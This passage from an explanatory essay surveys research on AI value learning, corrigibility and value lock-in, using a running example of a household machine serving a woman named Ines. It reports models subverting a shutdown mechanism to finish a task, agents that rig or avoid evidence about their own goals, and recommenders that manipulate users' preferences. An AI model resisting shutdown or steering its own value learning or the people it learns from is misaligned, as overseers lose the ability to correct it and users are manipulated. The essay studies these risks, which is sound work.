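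This result is weaker than it sounds because it permits the machine to defer but does not require it to. If Ines keeps the workshop because the studio isn't better on both counts, deferring scores 0 and 0 while building scores 10 and −20, so neither option beats the other. If she makes real errors while the machine is certain, deferring is still always worse.

Both scores are also Ines's own, rather than competing guesses about what she wants. A machine could treat competing guesses as incomparable too, and it would then have no reason to serve the spoiled salad. But it would then be acting only where all the guesses agree, so one far-fetched guess can block every useful action.

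The paper's other proposal gives every option two scores, one for obeying the current shutdown instruction and one for the task. The machine compares task scores only when options tie on obedience, so no task, however important, can outweigh an order to shut down. Ines could stop the lunch machine because its obedience would no longer depend on what her order revealed about her wants. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

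Designers would have to build in the first score, since machines may not learn it correctly from comparisons. They would also have to make shutdown safe, just as airlines keep a qualified pilot on board for when the autopilot disengages.

These results assume that the machine maximises the person's expected utility, reasons by Bayes' rule, and knows how noisy her choices are. Benavoli and colleagues reply to Neth that they include human error from the start, and that in their simulations approximate updating led to nearly the same decisions as more exact methods. They accept that a machine might not update as expected, and regard this as an open problem. Their assumption about noise is the most doubtful one for a value learner, because it cannot learn from behaviour alone how people err.

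The shutdown model also begins after Ines has decided whether to give the order. Benavoli and colleagues leave open what a machine might do before then, such as accepting a slightly worse result now to gain control over the button later. Carey's faulty machine does something similar when it takes a route that avoids the switch.

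## How provisional values become permanent

A learner that keeps revising its estimate can act on provisional values forever without making any of them permanent. *Lock-in*, a state in which nobody can in practice still change the values, needs a further cause.

A machine might do something that nobody can undo, or influence the evidence and the people it learns from until they confirm what it already does. An institution might preserve whatever values are in force. People might also revise their values step by step until nobody objects, even if the result would have appalled them at the start. Partial identifiability removes some of the usual protection against these outcomes, though it doesn't cause them directly.

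### Actions that nobody can undo

The machine looking after Ines's house is deciding whether to build a studio in her father's workshop. If the odds are 90 to 10 that she wants the space, building has an expected value of 7. If Ines will be home in a month and will explain what she wants, waiting has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 12 = 10.2$, so the machine waits. If nothing will ever distinguish the two candidate reward functions, waiting has a value of 0, so the machine builds.

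Keeping an option open is valuable to a learner that maximises expected reward only if it might later find out whether to use that option. The learner therefore has the least reason to avoid irreversible actions when it will never get more evidence about the reward function.

How much this matters depends on how many actions are irreversible. In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, one participant suggested assuming that a cautious human adviser never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. Another replied that this is usually impossible in the real world. The first answered that the assumption is roughly true because most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences.

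Acting on provisional values seems fine for everyday choices, since an app that picks the wrong road tonight can pick another tomorrow. But the unresolved part of the reward function can also determine whether an action is reversible. If Ines wants the space, the machine can undo a bad conversion by putting back a workbench and some shelves, but if she wants the workshop as her father left it, a new workbench won't replace the one he built. The machine therefore has to check that it could repair the damage under every candidate reward function that still fits the data.

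### Learners that choose their own lessons

Even a reversible decision stays in place if the learner avoids the evidence against it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that assigns a probability of one half to each of two values, baking cakes and causing deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth one point if baking cakes is the correct value, and each death is worth one point if causing deaths is. The agent can also ask its programmer which value is correct before it acts.

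If the agent can't predict the answer, asking is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$ expected points. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, worth an expected 1.5 points, so it asks. Suppose instead that it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its values stay at 50–50 until it hears the answer. Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1 point, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to get the answer.

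The fault is that the agent can foresee a change in its values without making that change now. A Bayesian can't do this with facts, because someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should already be convinced. Armstrong requires the same of values:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

$C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function. An agent that meets this condition and expects to hear "cake" already values cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

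The condition still leaves a gap. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which option is easy, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. Without this information, the agent would take whichever option turns out to be easy, for an expected 1.5 points. With it, the agent would take the hard one, for 1 point. It therefore avoids the source, even though listening would have left the odds between cake and death even. Armstrong closes the gap by requiring the equation to hold given any further fact, but he doesn't know how to build such an agent in general.

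He does describe an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from $u$ to $v$, it receives a constant that offsets whatever it expects to gain or lose, so it has no reason to block or encourage the change. But it would also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and it has no reason to maintain the part of itself that carries out such changes. Revision could therefore end through neglect, even if the agent never resists it.

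### What an agent must not be able to steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into two conditions on a learning process. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if learning consists only of finding out facts about the environment:

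$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible environment. $P(R \mid \mu)$ is a rule, fixed in advance, that links each environment to a reward function. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The paper's example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. In a simulation on a small grid, a banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father is nearer than the mother, but her answer counts as the correct one. The ordinary agent learns from whichever parent it asks. The corrected agent uses the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her.

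| What the agent expects | Type of process | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Corrected agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | Walks to the mother for an answer it could predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
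| Both give the same answer, each equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent refuses to learn. Until it asks, it gives each career half the weight, so the money is worth 5 to it. Asking would commit it to a career worth at most 1.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game and give it the goal of winning for that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want the opposing side to win. Both goals remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that processes that are unriggable but can be influenced generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. In the third row, for instance, a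 child who overheard both parents' answers could choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

A safe learning process is hard to recognise from its description. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A machine that asks a random guard and takes the answer as its goal has a proper learning process, though perhaps not the one its designers wanted. The process is not proper if the machine first works out which guard is truthful and accepts an answer only once it is certain. If it expects an inconvenient answer, it can stop just short of certainty, or use the delay to take control of the truthful guard.

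Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under some fixed policy. For example, they can tell a machine to maximise the reward function that people would have written down in an hour if the machine had never been switched on. The machine can write its own message, but that gives it no information about what people would have written.

Making a learner uninfluenceable prevents it from corrupting what it learns, but may also make its designers' normative assumptions permanent. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs, so designers must work out a great deal in advance. Where several reward functions fit everything people do, the rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ determines the choice between them, and no evidence can overturn it.

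Those assumptions can also be disastrous. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* described a rule that always selects the same reward function, which counts how much people smile. The agent can't rig the learning process, because there is nothing to learn, but it has a strong incentive to drug people into smiling.

### People who change with their machines

In the career example, each parent already had an answer, and the child could only choose whom to ask. Real people change their minds, sometimes because of the machine that is learning from them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that depends on the person's current state of mind.

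In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is worth 100. A system that maximises Bob's reward as he experiences it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because $-100 + 100 + 100$ is more than the 0 he gets if it does nothing.

A system could instead keep optimising the reward function Bob had when training began. This protects him if he started out as a sceptic. If he was already a believer, the system keeps him one, and pulls him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodic retraining may not end it, because Bob would still be a believer when the developers asked him again, and his answers would be new evidence in favour of what the system was already doing.

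"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious accepts only policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as inaction. In the paper's example, where an AI can change the preferences of a user called Bob, only inaction meets that standard. The reward values in the example don't determine which version of Bob the AI should serve, because the same values could describe a pupil who hates practising the piano until he can play, and most people would then approve of the influence.

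Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, ask what happens to a whole population of people with personal assistants. In their model, $V$ stands for a user's values, $M$ for the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. With a single user, the equations are

$$\dot V = \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V) \qquad\qquad \dot M = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

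The assistant pulls the user towards its picture with strength $\alpha$, and experience pulls the user towards $E$ with strength $w$. The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the user ends up trailing behind them by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\; v$$

With the paper's default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), the user lags 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.4 increases the lag to 100 steps. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.4 instead reduces it to 25, so a faster-learning assistant does much less harm. The user and the assistant stay $v/\lambda$ apart however strong the pull is, so the user may not notice that anything is wrong.

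Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but in these equations the effect is mostly a delay. If conditions stop changing, the user and the assistant both eventually reach $E$. After a sudden shock, the remaining gap halves about every 31 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and about every 89 steps when it is 0.5. In the paper's simulation of an extreme shock, the strongly influenced population looks trapped, but the run ended only 120 steps after the shock.

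The gap becomes permanent only in limiting cases. If the assistant never updates ($\lambda = 0$), the default settings leave the user two thirds of the way from $E$ towards the assistant's old picture. If experience has no influence ($w = 0$), the user and the assistant settle between their starting points. The second case is the closest to partial identifiability. The model assumes that experience gives people feedback about which values would serve them best, and without it, nothing corrects the user or the assistant.

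There is good evidence that AI can change people's views. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time. In another experiment they cite, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent for at least two months. The second result also counts against the idea that provisional values become permanent, since it shows that AI can weaken views people have held for years.

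It is less clear what happens when developers train new models on the views of people influenced by earlier models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) conjectures that this loop reduces the diversity of opinion and can entrench false beliefs, and demonstrates the mechanism in simulations. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects "genuinely unknown" and questions whether an AI-free baseline of human behaviour still exists. Without one, it would be harder to distinguish people's own preferences from those they learned from earlier models.

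### Machines that keep values as they are

People could also preserve values on purpose. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that it would be feasible to hold values stable for millions of years if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They say much less about how likely such stability is.

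Past regimes changed because leaders died, supporters rebelled, foreign armies invaded or new technology favoured other ways of life. An institution run by loyal AI systems would not depend on mortal leaders or on soldiers who might switch sides. It could also store its values in far more detail than any text can by preserving a whole artificial mind. The institution could consult that mind about each new case, such as a new technology, whereas nobody can consult the people who wrote the Bible.

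Copying would protect this record from decay. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted, the chance that most of five copies are corrupted is about 1 in 100,000. With nine copies, it is about 1 in 80 million.

The harder problem is that minds change as they learn. For important decisions, the institution could wake an unaltered copy of the original mind, or give several copies different backgrounds and let them vote. It could keep its AI systems away from ideas that might shift their values, and at the extreme it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

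Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing values and fending off threats solid, but they are less certain about their arguments for keeping AI systems' motives stable. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because a stagnant civilisation could do that. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

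Values can become permanent before value learning is finished. Error correction keeps every copy identical to the original, whether or not the original was right. An institution that preserved Ines's machine would preserve its 90/10 odds, its scales and its decision rule as faithfully as it would preserve correct ones.

One argument that lock-in is likely in the long run is that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1 percent a year, the probability is 63 percent after a thousand years and above 99.99 percent after ten thousand. But the argument depends on the chance staying fixed. If the chance halved every century, the probability of ever entering a stable state would be only about 18 percent.

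Finnveden and colleagues' strongest scenario also requires an institution with unchallenged military and economic power and AI systems that reliably pursue its goals. They think stability might take much less effort, for example if people stopped ageing and technology stopped advancing. They also count a feature as locked in once it has become much more predictable. By that standard, a thoughtful society that could change its values but probably won't has locked them in too, which they acknowledge is a drawback of their definition.

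### Reflection that ends where nobody objects

People in a thoughtful society might stop revising their values because they see no reason to continue. In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Armstrong argues that this is weak evidence that their values are good. His examples include lotus-eaters, whose pursuit of pleasure has left them in a stupor they don't want to leave, and uploaded minds that competition has driven to erase their own identities, so that nobody is left to object. Both outcomes are stable, but neither is what people wanted at the start.

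Armstrong calls such a stopping condition *local* because it depends only on the final situation, not on the starting point or the path taken. He illustrates the danger with a game in which two players each name a number and receive about that many euros, with a two-euro bonus for the lower number. If both start at 100 and each considers only the next small change, they keep undercutting each other until they are close to zero.

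Values can drift in the same way. Suppose someone's ideal is a point on a line, and the loss from missing it is the square of the distance. If the ideal moves one unit in the same direction ten times, each new ideal has a loss of only 1 measured from the previous one, but the last has a loss of 100 measured from the original.

Armstrong suggests three remedies:

- **Tie the process to its starting point.** The process pays a penalty for moving far from people's initial values. These are not well defined, but some outcomes are clearly further away than others.
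- **Stop agents from steering it.** Removing rigging and influence turns a targeted drift into a random walk, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.
- **Restrict the methods.** Designers could forbid coercion, for example, or allow only relaxed conversation. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define these terms well enough, or that limits suited to humans would restrain a machine that is far more persuasive.

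In the comments, he proposes measuring the distance from one utility function to another by the regret, under the first, of a machine that maximises the second. By this measure, the distance from the candidate that favours the space to the one that favours the workshop is 12 points, and the distance in the other direction is 32. A penalty for drifting therefore depends on which candidate is the starting point, which the data did not determine. If the starting point comes from the prior, the penalty helps to preserve the prior.

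One commenter objected that values distant from our own need not be bad. The commenter cared a great deal about reducing intense suffering, but would not mind if their descendants replaced literature, democracy and even the human species with something incomprehensible, as long as those descendants were happy. Armstrong replied that such descendants' values would not be far from the commenter's own in the sense that matters.

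One commenter doubted that stability was the problem, since a future that alternated between lotus-eaters and mindless uploads would be just as bad. The commenter also thought it reasonable to follow moral truth, if it exists, even to somewhere very unfamiliar. Armstrong answered that if the destination is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable. A commenter on *uninfluenceable agents* asked why anyone should care about values that appear only at the end of a long reflection, unless they already care about where that reflection leads.

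Armstrong's demand is reasonable for outcomes that people can already imagine and judge. It is hard to meet on questions where people have no settled view, and a starting point then gives them little to reflect on.

### Whether learners converge anyway

The argument so far suggests that early mistakes can persist. Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* that a value learner that starts close enough to the right values will correct its own mistakes, so its designers don't have to get everything right the first time. The *basin of attraction* is the range of starting points from which the learner can correct itself in this way.

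Dearnaley gives three requirements. The AI must be willing to change its goals, it must care what humans want, and each round of changes must on balance bring it closer to human values without taking it out of the basin.

An AI that uses its current goals to judge whether to replace them will always decide against it, and one that uses the proposed goals will always decide in favor. Neither result is informative, so the AI has to investigate what its makers would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It must also reject any change that would stop it from seeing the need for further changes.

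Dearnaley argues that a capable AI could work most of this out for itself. It would realise that humans built it for a purpose, that they make mistakes, and that it probably contains some. It would also have an enormous amount of evidence, because much of what humans have written concerns what they want. But Dearnaley warns that an AI trained only to imitate human writing would probably acquire human self-interest, and would then almost certainly start outside the basin. The essay lists what an AI would need to know to follow the argument, but doesn't measure how large the basin is.

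Convergence is plausible where evidence exists, for example on how often people miss deadlines. Where no evidence exists, the basin is like a valley with a flat floor. A ball released on its slopes rolls to the floor, but where it stops depends on where it started. Similarly, two machines that start with different odds about Ines's workshop can learn everything there is to learn and still treat it differently.

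Dearnaley allows that the ideal set of goals may be only a direction of improvement, and that if the possible improvements begin to diverge, the AI would be stuck unless someone could resolve the ambiguity in its purpose. So the convergence argument gives a reason to expect learners to reach the right equivalence class, but it gives no way to select a member of that class.

### Revising without finishing

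People can live indefinitely under laws that are never final. A legislature can repeal a law without proving that the law was wrong. It needs only enough votes, and the next legislature can reverse the decision. Legislatures can therefore still revise laws when they have no evidence about which law is best.

A value learner that treats objections only as evidence lacks this protection, because an objection it expects under every candidate reward function changes nothing. To make a machine's values revisable in the way laws are, its designers would have to give certain decisions authority over it even when those decisions give it no new information. Finnveden and colleagues describe such an institution, which resists all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as voting or moral reflection. They note that protecting those sources might require some of the same methods as locking in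 particular values.

Revising the values without evidence can limit the damage from a wrong guess, though it won't bring them any closer to the truth. Taking the town road loses Ines 10 points an evening if she likes the river, and taking the river road loses her 5 if she dislikes motorways. An app that sends her through the town one evening in three loses an average of 3.3 points an evening in either case, so it avoids the risk of losing 5 every evening for good. At even odds, however, always taking the river road loses less on average, at 2.5 points. Alternating also works only for decisions that the app can make afresh each evening, so it can't be used for rebuilding the workshop.

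Similarly, AI developers can at any time revise the documents that set out the values they want their models to follow, but a new version affects a model only once the developer trains or instructs the model with it. If the developer has published a model's weights, other people can keep running the old model, and later revisions of the document won't change how their copies behave.
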